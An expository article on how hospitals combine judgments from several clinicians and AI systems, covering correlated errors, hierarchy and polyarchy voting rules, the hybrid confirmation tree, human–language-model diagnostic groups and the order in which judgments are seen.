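# How organisations arrange several people and several AI systems in high-risk decisions

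## From one clinician and one AI system to many of each

Many high-risk decisions involve several people and several AI systems. In a hospital, software may mark a scan, two doctors may read it, and a senior colleague may settle the case if they disagree. The *configuration* of a decision is which people and AI systems take part, in what order, and with what information and authority. Researchers in medicine, statistics, computer science and organisation studies have each worked on parts of the subject. Most of their experiments study the smallest configuration, AI as advisor, in which one person sees one AI recommendation and then decides.

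### Two cases and six features

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram because the second may catch a cancer that the first missed. A programme can also add an algorithm that gives each image a suspicion score. If the readers agree, the woman gets either a routine letter or an invitation to further tests. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a panel decides. This step, called arbitration, can dismiss a correct suspicion as well as a false one.

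The arrangement is looser when a patient gets worse on a general ward. One program computes an early-warning score from pulse, breathing and blood pressure, another estimates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a third raises an alarm about kidney function. The nurse considers all three along with what she observes at the bedside. She may call a junior doctor, who may call the consultant, the senior doctor in charge of the patient. Such alerts are common. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm, in which 66% used predictive risk alerts and 49% had found workarounds to reduce alerts. The poll is small and the percentages are rough.

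Six features are enough to describe both cases.

| Feature | Mammogram | Ward patient |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two radiologists, an algorithm, sometimes an arbitrator | Nurse, junior doctor, consultant, three alert systems |
| Order | Readers in turn or in parallel, arbitrator last | Alerts at any hour, then nurse, junior doctor, consultant |
| What each sees | The programme decides whether the second reader sees the first opinion and the algorithm's score | The nurse has the patient and every alert; the consultant may have only a summary by telephone |
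| Combination rule | Agreement stands | No written rule; each clinician weighs what arrives |
| Escalation trigger | Disagreement between readers | A score above a threshold, or a worried nurse |
| Final authority | Arbitrator or panel | Consultant |

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. A decision right is the recognised authority to make, block, override or reverse a given decision. Final authority is one such right, and a configuration can distribute these rights among its members. For example, a nurse may have the right to summon a doctor but not to start antibiotics.

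The order in which a person and an AI work may affect how often both are wrong on the same case. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who worked in series with an AI agent and physicians who worked concurrently with it. In the serial group, physician and AI were both wrong in 39.0% to 42.7% of cases, and only one was right in 6.1% to 14.6%. The concurrent group's answers correlated less with the AI's, with no loss of accuracy. However, the two groups consisted of different physicians, and only the concurrent group included residents, so the order of work may not explain the whole difference.

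Influence over decisions can also shift while formal authority stays where it was. In *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, Jadad (2026) asks, for each configuration, who frames the problem, who challenges the options, who decides and who answers for the outcome. In one of his examples, a hospital's AI triage system sets the default priority of patients, and that order stands unless clinicians use their limited power to override it. Jadad's framework is conceptual, and he gives no figures on how often this happens.

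### Measuring errors, separately and together

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each judge the same 100 cases without seeing the other's answer. Twenty of the patients have the disease, which is a far higher share than any screening programme would find but keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the case | 15 | 4 | 19 |
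| Only the radiologist flags it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Only the AI flags it | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 3 | 68 | 71 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a reader correctly flags. The radiologist flags 15 + 1 = 16 of 20, which is 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that a reader correctly clears. The radiologist clears 4 + 68 = 72 of 80, which is 90%. The AI has the same sensitivity and specificity.

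Those figures don't show whether the two readers err on the same patients. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the 20 diseased patients, which is fewer than one person. In the table, both miss the same three. Two judges have *correlated errors* when they make mistakes on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. As a result, a clinic that recalls every patient whom either reader flags finds 17 of the 20, rather than the roughly 19 it would have found with independent errors.

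A common measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers agree on 90 of the 100 cases. Each flags 24% of them, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.24² + 0.76² ≈ 0.635, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) ≈ 0.73. A high kappa can mean that the second reader adds little, because shared mistakes count as agreement. If the same two readers erred independently, kappa would drop to about 0.43, but the pair would be more useful.

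### What studies of single pairs found

The first large synthesis of experiments pairing people with AI is now two years old. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (MIT Sloan, 2024), pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly on AI that was not generative. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

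Across 370 effect sizes, human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64). They did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average they fell short of *synergy*, meaning a combination more accurate than either partner. Results varied widely, and much of the variation came from which partner was stronger alone. Combinations did better than either partner when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

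Two tasks from one experiment in the set illustrate the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55% accuracy, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result mainly applies to AI used as an advisor. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate subtasks in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

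The same researchers returned to the question in October 2026 with experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Dividing the labour was associated with better results on both comparisons, but the experiments differed in many other ways. Human audits of the pipeline covered only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments now support the same main finding.

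An average does not explain what a successful pair does differently. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the conditions. They describe each case by three digits, 1 for right and 0 for wrong: the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment, and the final decision. The pattern 101 is a case in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person's view prevailed. In 010 the AI was right and the final decision went against it. Suppose also that whenever person and AI agree, their shared answer stands. Most terms then cancel, and two lines remain:

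final accuracy − AI accuracy = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

final accuracy − person's accuracy = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

Synergy requires both Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction to be positive. Human Correction is positive when the person is right more often than wrong in cases where the final decision sides with them against the AI. Algorithmic Correction is positive when the same is true of the AI in cases where the decision sides with it against the person. Synergy therefore depends on how the pair resolves disagreements, and cannot be determined only from how accurate each partner is when working alone.

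Campagner and colleagues then examined seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and decided again. Three showed synergy. The largest gain was on spinal X-rays, where final accuracy was 88%, against 79% for the clinicians alone and 78% for the AI, even though the final decision sometimes departed from an answer that both had given. The general form of the theorem allows for this if the corrections outweigh the harm. In a study of colorectal lesions, endoscopists kept their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed, rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. Final accuracy was 80%, against 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI.

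In the other four datasets, the AI was the more accurate partner and Human Correction failed. The paper calls this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. The counts fit that explanation poorly. In the knee MRI study, radiologists gave up a correct first judgment for a wrong AI answer 21 times, but kept a wrong first judgment despite a correct AI answer 238 times. The imbalance runs in the same direction in the other three datasets. These clinicians seem to have used the AI too little, or without much sense of when it was right. The sample is also mixed. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI, and only one of those showed synergy, while both studies of a real tool did.

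### Why pair results do not add up

The ward patient has three clinicians and three alert systems, which form fifteen pairs: nine of a person and an AI, three of two people, and three of two AI systems. Experiments on AI as advisor study only one of the nine person-AI pairs. *RareLens* (2026), an evaluation of a language-model system for rare diseases, warns against assuming that human and AI performance simply add up, even within one pair. For larger groups, *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) argues that studying interactions one at a time can miss feedback between them, and that a bias in one component may grow when it interacts with others. That paper sets out a research agenda, so it gives reasons to look for these effects but does not measure them.

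When one person works with one AI advisor, the person settles any disagreement. But an organisation needs a rule for cases where two radiologists differ over the same algorithm's output. It can act on any single suspicion, require two, or bring in someone else. In the hybrid confirmation tree, for instance, a person and an AI judge the case independently, and a second person is brought in only if they disagree. Each option strikes a different balance between missed cases and false alarms, and an experiment with one reader doesn't show which is preferable.

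When clinicians share errors, combining their individual results as if they were independent overstates how well they perform together. Suppose that, in a study of one radiologist working with one AI system, the AI's advice raises the radiologist's sensitivity from 80% to 90%. If two such radiologists read every case and patients are recalled when either is suspicious, they would miss only 1% of cancers if their remaining errors were independent. If both miss exactly the cancers that the AI misses, they would miss 10%, and the second radiologist would add no sensitivity. A study of a single radiologist and AI system provides no way to determine which outcome would occur.

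Clinicians and AI systems make some of the same errors even before anyone sees advice. In the colorectal data, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 readings, compared with about 663 expected if their errors were independent. The endoscopists had committed to these first judgments before seeing the AI's answer, so its influence can't explain the overlap. Difficult lesions are a more likely cause. On a ward, shared errors may come from the patient record. One wrong oxygen reading can distort several alert scores, so three alarms caused by the same mistake can look like three separate pieces of evidence.

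Adding participants also adds waiting time. The two readers in the 100-case table disagree on ten cases. At that rate, a unit reading 300 mammograms a day would send 30 to arbitration. At three minutes each, those would take an hour and a half of a senior radiologist's time. Making the algorithm more sensitive could lengthen the queue without anyone having planned for it. Pair experiments usually measure accuracy per case, which doesn't account for waiting time or added work. In the poll of nurses that TechTarget reported, 63% said that AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% said they spent more time validating or correcting AI output.

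When several clinicians share responsibility for a patient, each can leave a problem to the others. For example, the nurse assumes the junior doctor has seen the sepsis alert, the junior doctor assumes the nurse would call if the patient looked ill, and the consultant is reassured by hearing nothing. All three may be acting reasonably on what they know. A formal right to override the AI may not help much either, since only 38% of the polled nurses felt safe overriding AI.

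### Where hospitals use AI agents in 2026

An AI agent plans and carries out the steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. By February 2026, US health systems were using agents mostly for administration, their executives told Becker's Hospital Review. At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, one agent sorts all incoming IT tickets and had handled over 150,000 in five months. Other agents there answer staff questions about human resources, check clinical documentation against insurers' requirements and reschedule appointments. Northwestern Medicine had early success with documentation support and coding, but its vice president of information services said high-stakes clinical work was "in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, was using agents for follow-up after discharge and testing before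 surgery, but only within those departments.

*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 20 October that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still ruled out some uses of AI. Overall adoption is hard to estimate. In Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), 52.7% of 182 healthcare operators had at least one live agentic workflow, but the firm selected its panel and does not present the figure as a national rate. Only 36.8% rated their organisations very or fully ready to govern agents that act within set policies while people manage the exceptions.

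AI in the broader sense is much more common. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) of 1,692 US physicians, over 80% of respondents used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. On 13 October, the association released a non-binding framework for agents with clinical functions. According to Kallur's summary, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its principle is that an agent should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. Few agents could meet that standard yet. A November review of clinical agents (Ardic, 2026) found mainly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

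## Combining independent judgments from people and AI

An organisation that collects several opinions on a case needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Such rules are easiest to study in *independent aggregation*, where each person and each AI system judges the case without seeing the others' answers, and a fixed rule combines the answers. The group's error rates then depend on the rule, how accurate the members are and how much their mistakes overlap.

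### Hierarchy, polyarchy and majority vote

The theory comes from economics. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) considered people who evaluate projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. They argued that an organisation's architecture, meaning who gathers what information and who communicates it to whom, affects how these individual errors combine. They compared two extremes: a *hierarchy*, in which every decision-maker must approve a project, and a *polyarchy*, in which one approval is enough.

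In diagnosis, "yes" usually means flagging a case as disease. Let each reader have a sensitivity of s and a false-alarm rate of f, which is one minus the specificity. If n readers err independently:

hierarchy: flags sⁿ of true cases and fⁿ of non-cases

polyarchy: flags 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ of true cases and 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of non-cases

The radiologist in the earlier 100-case example had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. With more readers of the same quality, the rules give these results.

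| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 90% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 99% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 81% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 97.2% |

A hierarchy raises fewer false alarms than a polyarchy but misses more disease. In a screening round of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the polyarchy would find about 58 cancers and recall 1,889 healthy women. The hierarchy would find about 38 cancers and recall 99 healthy women. The polyarchy would therefore raise about 93 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how unpleasant and expensive the follow-up tests are, and on how much harm a late diagnosis does.

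Whether a rule is a hierarchy or a polyarchy also depends on which answer counts as yes. If two doctors must both agree before a patient goes home, the rule is a hierarchy for discharge but a polyarchy for keeping the patient in hospital, since one doctor's objection is enough to do that.

Committees fall between the extremes and act when a set number of members agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how large each kind of body should be and how much consensus a committee should require, given that each further evaluation has a cost. Christensen and Knudsen (2010), in *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, studied other intermediate forms. According to the summary in *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), these forms can reach error trade-offs that neither extreme allows, but they require consulting more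 people.

The majority of three in the table is a committee with a quorum of two, and it does better than the single reader in both columns. This improvement requires that the members be right more often than not and that their errors not overlap too much. The first condition matters because voting amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but this drops to 35% if each is right only 40% of the time.

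### The hybrid confirmation tree, step by step

A majority vote of three doctors is expensive. The hybrid confirmation tree replaces one doctor with an AI system and calls in the second doctor only when the first doctor and the AI disagree. The second doctor's answer is then final.

Berger and colleagues derive the tree's accuracy for decisions with two possible answers. Let pH be the probability that a person is right and pM the probability that the AI is right. We assume for now that all the people are equally accurate and that all errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways.

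| First person | AI | Second person | Probability | If pH = 0.80 and pM = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | pH·pM | 0.680 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | pH²(1 − pM) | 0.096 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − pH)pM·pH | 0.136 |
| Total | | | | 0.912 |

The first person reads every case, and the second reads only those on which the first person and the AI disagree. The expected number of human readings is therefore

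2 − [pH·pM + (1 − pH)(1 − pM)]

where the square bracket is the probability of agreement. In the example this is 2 − (0.68 + 0.03) = 1.29. A majority vote of three people, in which the third reads only if the first two disagree, would be right 89.6% of the time and need 2.32 readings. The tree is slightly more accurate and saves about one reading per case.

The tree's accuracy minus the human majority's simplifies to 2pH(1 − pH)(pM − pH). The tree is therefore more accurate than the human majority if the AI is right more often than people are, and less accurate if it is right less often. When people and the AI are equally accurate, the tree is as accurate as the majority vote and needs exactly one fewer human reading per case.

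The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote of all three judges, even when the third is not consulted. This is useful when the two people differ in skill, because the more skilled one can go second and read fewer cases without reducing accuracy. With a junior doctor who is right 80% of the time, a senior who is right 90% of the time, and the same AI, the tree is right 94.1% of the time whichever doctor goes first. If the senior goes second, she reads only 29% of the cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) recommend using senior staff this way in *Beyond AI advice*, a companion paper that mainly compares the tree with AI as advisor.

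It also follows that the tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people would oppose it. Its advantage over using the AI alone is

pH²(1 − pM) − (1 − pH)²pM

which is the share of cases in which two people rightly outvote the AI, minus the share in which they wrongly do so. With people at 80%, the tree beats the AI alone as long as the AI is right less than 94.1% of the time. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the figure depends heavily on independent errors.

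### When the judges share mistakes

Doctors and AI systems often fail on the same cases, as the endoscopists and the AI did with colorectal lesions. Berger and colleagues represent this overlap with a simple model that treats the first person as a leader. The AI gives the leader's answer with probability α and otherwise judges independently. The copying is a mathematical device, since an AI that was trained on doctors' labels, or that misreads the same blurred images, can produce the same overlap without seeing anyone's answer.

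Set both accuracies to 0.80 and let the AI copy the first person half the time. When that person is right, the AI is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. When the person is wrong, the AI is right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. If the second person still judges independently, the tree's accuracy is

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.848

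With independent errors it would have been 0.896. Meanwhile, disagreement between the first person and the AI halves, from 32% of cases to 16%.

Agreement has risen while accuracy has fallen because the share of cases in which both are wrong has tripled, from 4% to 12%. The tree closes all of these cases without asking a second person. Agreement is also weaker evidence than before, since a shared answer was right 94% of the time when the judgments were independent but is right only 86% of the time with the copying. The arbitration queue has shrunk by half, and a manager who looked only at the queue could easily mistake that for progress.

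When leader and follower are equally accurate, the copying probability equals Cohen's kappa, so this example has a kappa of 0.5. A low kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If one judge is right 90% of the time and another 60%, their kappa cannot exceed about 0.29, even if the weaker judge makes every mistake the better one makes.

People share mistakes with each other too, so an AI that errs independently can be more useful than its accuracy alone suggests. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time, and the second and third each copy the first half the time, their majority vote is right in only 82.4% of cases. Replacing the second or third doctor with an AI that errs independently and is also right 80% of the time raises this to 84.8%. If the AI were right only 65% of the time, the vote would still be right in 82.4% of cases.

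Berger and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a wide range of accuracies. The tree can beat the human majority even with an AI less accurate than the people, if the people's answers correlate strongly with each other but weakly with the AI's. When all the answers correlate strongly, no combination of accuracies lets the tree beat both the human majority and the AI alone.

### Turning the tree into a hierarchy or a polyarchy

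Most diagnostic AI systems produce a probability, and whoever sets up the system chooses the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. In the tree, moving the threshold also changes the decision rule.

At a threshold of 1, the AI flags nothing. If the first person also clears the case, it is closed as negative. If the first person flags it, the second person decides. A case therefore counts as positive only if both people flag it, which is a hierarchy of two. At a threshold of 0, the AI flags everything. If the first person also flags the case, it is closed as positive. If the first person clears it, the second person decides. A case therefore counts as positive if either person flags it, which is a polyarchy of two.

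If each person has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and errors are independent, the tree's sensitivity is 0.64 + 0.32 × the AI's sensitivity. Its false-alarm rate is 0.01 + 0.18 × the AI's false-alarm rate. The AI settings in the two middle rows below are invented but plausible.

| AI setting | AI sensitivity | AI false-alarm rate | Tree sensitivity | Tree specificity | Non-cases needing a second reader |
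|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 64% | 99% | 10% |
| Balanced | 80% | 10% | 89.6% | 97.2% | 18% |
| Lenient | 95% | 30% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 34% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 96% | 81% | 90% |

The last column matters for staffing because nearly everyone in a screening programme is a non-case. Moving from the balanced to the lenient setting gains about 5 points of sensitivity and nearly doubles the number of second readings. A technical team could change the setting in a minute, but the radiology department would need more staff time to do the extra readings.

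A receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate at every threshold. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the tree's curve had the same general shape as the AI's own, but at a lower level of performance. The two formulas also explain this pattern, because the two people limit how far the AI can move the outcome in either direction. In every dataset, at least one threshold gave fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the human majority vote.

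### The tree on six datasets

The reanalysis covered six published datasets in which people and an AI had judged the same cases and the correct answer was known. The last column gives the tree's gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a majority vote of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
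| Skin cancer, images from other cameras | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Winner of a detection contest | 7.9 |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Logistic regression on age and prior crimes | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 online participants | Time-series model | 10.4 |
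| Geopolitical forecasts, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

For each case, Berger and colleagues took every ordered pair of people who had judged it, placed the AI's answer between them and applied the tree's rule. The tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human readings than the majority vote. It also beat majorities of up to 15 people in all six datasets. Groups of that size should have been very hard to beat if people's errors had been independent, so the result suggests that people were making the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, people did agree more with each other than with the AI, after correction for chance.

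The gains in the table come from the AI threshold that worked best for the tree. This could have exaggerated the gains, but the results held when the researchers chose the threshold on one part of the data and tested it on another. A more serious limitation is that nobody in these datasets was asked to break a tie. The researchers used the second person's ordinary first judgment as the tie-breaking vote. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might take longer or become more cautious. In breast screening, an arbitrator or panel that sees the earlier opinions is not casting an independent vote.

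The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than individual people. Since the tree overrules the AI only when two people oppose it, those pairs must have been wrong more often than right in every dataset. This would be unlikely if errors were independent, unless the AI was much more accurate than the people. Shared errors make it much more likely. Suppose two people are each 80% accurate, but the second copies the first half the time. When both oppose an independent AI, overruling it improves accuracy only if the AI is less than 86% accurate, compared with the earlier limit of 94%.

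Better AI makes the problem worse. If people are right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a tree with a perfect AI would be right 96% of the time, because two mistaken people would outvote the AI in the other 4% of cases. With the half-copying between people, the tree would be right 88% of the time.

### Accountability as a reason to keep the second person

Berger and colleagues reply that accuracy is not the only requirement. They argue that laws such as the European AI Act, professional guidance and public trust often call for a person who can answer for a high-stakes decision, and that even advanced AI systems can fail unexpectedly. The tree ensures that at least one person approves every final decision, which in their view makes AI usable in sensitive areas where full automation is not acceptable.

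When there are only two possible answers, the guarantee follows from the design, but it is weaker than it seems. When the first person and the AI agree, the person has not examined the AI's answer and does not know whether their own will be final. They can explain the decision on clinical grounds, which has some value for a patient or a court, but they have not overseen the AI in the ordinary sense of checking its work.

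Changing the order of the judges shows the weakness more clearly. If two people judge first and the AI settles any disagreement, the final answer is still whatever two of the three judges chose, so the same independent judgments lead to the same decision in every case. At least one person has still approved that decision, although the AI now has the final say. A hospital that cares who has final authority therefore needs a stricter standard than approval by at least one person.

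Oversight might also mean catching the AI's mistakes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues report data on this from ten datasets, four of them medical. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person disagreed with it only 47% of the time. These second people had not seen the AI's answer, so those who agreed with it when it was wrong had made the same mistake independently.

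Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. Always siding with the AI would therefore have been right in about 62% of disagreements. Combining the two rates with these shares gives about 62% for the second person as well. The published figures are rounded averages, and in some of the ten datasets the tree beat the AI alone. On average, though, the second person changed who was responsible for the disputed decisions without making them more accurate.

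A better reason to keep people involved is that the AI may fail unexpectedly. Suppose a new scanner reduces the AI's accuracy from 85% to 60% while the two doctors stay at 80%. If errors are independent, the tree's accuracy falls by only 8 points, from 91.2% to 83.2%, compared with 25 points for the AI alone. Disagreements would rise from 29% of cases to 44%, which staff would probably notice. None of the six datasets could show this benefit, because each came from testing a working AI on a fixed set of cases. The protection would be weaker if the scanner produced poor images that misled the doctors as well.

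### Weighted groups of doctors and language models

The tree gives every vote the same weight and handles questions with two answers. But much of diagnosis is open-ended, and some judges deserve more weight than others. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) built a method for these conditions in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals, and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted there. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave a ranked list of five diagnoses for each case.

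The researchers first matched each answer to a code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, so that synonyms and spelling variants counted as one diagnosis. They then gave each diagnosis points equal to the weight of its source divided by its rank on that source's list.

For instance, a physician with weight 1 lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism. A model with weight 1.5 lists pulmonary embolism, heart failure and pneumonia, in that order. Pulmonary embolism gets 1/2 + 1.5 = 2 points, pneumonia gets 1 + 1.5/3 = 1.5, and heart failure gets 1.5/2 = 0.75. The group's first choice is pulmonary embolism.

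The weights came from a separate fifth of the cases. Every source started with a weight of 1 and gained more for each correct answer, with a larger gain when more of the others were wrong. In a group of five, a source gained 0.8 if it was the only one to find the right diagnosis, and each correct source gained 0.2 if four were right. Many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, so the physicians all shared one average weight. A hospital would need records of past performance to set its own weights, but mixed groups generally did better than individual physicians and models even with equal weights.

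Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. All five models combined did better than 85% of physicians on the cases those physicians had attempted. Even so, adding one physician improved every model. Adding the best model, the second-best model or all five to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

A weaker judge can help a stronger one here because they fail on different cases. The models' lists omitted the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually first. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. Models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both sides were wrong, so a second model was less likely than a physician to correct the first.

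Open-ended questions also help the group because wrong answers can differ. Two judges who are both wrong about whether a lesion is cancer must give the same answer. When judges choose from the more than 83,000 disorders in the terminology, their wrong diagnoses tend to differ, so points accumulate on the right one. The success of these groups therefore does not show that the tree would do equally well on a binary screening decision, or the reverse.

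Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for clinical practice. Editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value, which may have excluded both very common and very rare presentations. The study measured neither treatment nor harm to patients. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model may leave fewer errors for a physician to correct. The method produces a ranked list that somebody still has to act on. If a physician uses the list as advice, the final decision is no longer an aggregate of independent judgments.

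### Different information and different errors

In 2021, Phanish Puranam proposed treating work between people and AI as a problem of organisation design, in which both can do the same task separately before someone combines their answers. Vivek Choudhary and colleagues later distinguished digital data, which an AI can use, from knowledge that people gain through experience, which the AI cannot access. According to Berger and colleagues, Choudhary's team argues that combined judgments are most likely to outperform either the person or the AI alone when both kinds of information are valuable for the decision.

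A sepsis model may detect a slow trend across hundreds of measurements that no nurse has time to plot. The nurse may know that a usually talkative patient has hardly spoken since lunch. Because each has information the other lacks, their mistakes should overlap less than those of two people reading the same chart.

The studies of skin cancer and written cases did not properly test the effect of giving people and AI different information. The dermatologists and the image classifier judged the same pictures, and the physicians and language models read the same text. Their errors differed even though they had the same information. But a dermatologist in a clinic can also touch the lesion and ask how long it has been there. Benchmarks that leave out such information may understate what a person adds, as well as what an AI would add if it could search a patient's whole record.

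### An AI that settles disagreements between clinicians

A psychiatric study reversed the roles and also gave people and AI different information. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, at three German hospitals. The clinicians watched up to three recorded interviews in which the same actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia, and recorded whether each of 100 symptoms was present, absent or impossible to assess. Ten language models rated the same symptoms from transcripts alone. Three senior psychiatrists had agreed on the reference answers.

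The researchers then formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same interview. The pairs disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. The study compared three ways of settling these disagreements: choosing one of the two ratings at random, using the rating of a board-certified psychiatrist (one who had completed specialist training), and using GPT-5.1's rating. Accuracy on the disputed ratings was as follows:

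| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified psychiatrist | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

Both kinds of tie-breaker beat random choice in every interview. GPT-5.1 did slightly better than the psychiatrists in the depression and mania interviews, and worse in the schizophrenia interview. There it failed on all nine symptoms that depend on watching the patient, such as restlessness and unusual movements, about which the transcript contained little or nothing. The people had information that the AI lacked, and giving the AI the last word would have discarded it. A better rule might send disputes about visible symptoms to a psychiatrist and the rest to the AI, though Lenz and colleagues did not test such a rule.

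The comparison with board-certified psychiatrists is weak because there were only eight for mania, nine for depression and three for schizophrenia. GPT-5.1 was the best of ten models on the same three interviews, so its result is probably better than it would be on new ones. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, and the study did not test having the two clinicians discuss the disputed symptom. All the disagreements came from simulated pairs, and no clinician saw or responded to the AI's decision.

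When two clinicians disagreed about depression, choosing one of their ratings at random was right 42% of the time. At most one of them can be right, so random choice is right half as often as one of the two is. This means that one clinician was right in 84% of these disputes and neither was in the other 16%. Neither was right in 8% of disputes about mania and 18% of those about schizophrenia. A tie-breaker can correct these cases only if it is free to give a third answer. If the tie-breaker is an AI, the final rating would then be one that neither clinician had given.

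## Who sees whose judgment, and in what order

In independent aggregation, the judges don't see each other's answers, whereas people using AI as an advisor see its answer before making the final decision. The order in which people and AI see each other's answers can change what they conclude and how often they make the same mistake.

### Four orders and the errors they invite

Suppose an emergency doctor and an AI system both examine an X-ray of an injured wrist. They can do so in four orders.

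| Order | What happens | What influences what | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The doctor reads the AI's answer, then looks at the image | The AI's answer shapes the doctor's search from the start | Anchoring, over-reliance |
| Person first, with revision | The doctor commits to an answer, sees the AI's and may change | The AI's answer can affect only the final decision | Under-reliance |
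| Simultaneous display | The image and the AI's answer appear together | The AI's influence depends on where the doctor looks first | Over-reliance or under-reliance |
| Blind parallel judgment | Each answers without seeing the other's answer, and a rule combines them | Neither influences the other | A mistake that both make looks like agreement |

*Anchoring* means staying too close to the first answer you see. If the AI marks a fracture on the thumb side of the wrist, the doctor may look there and miss a second fracture elsewhere. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. For example, a doctor who has already written "no fracture" may reject the AI's correct finding of one because changing the answer means admitting a mistake.

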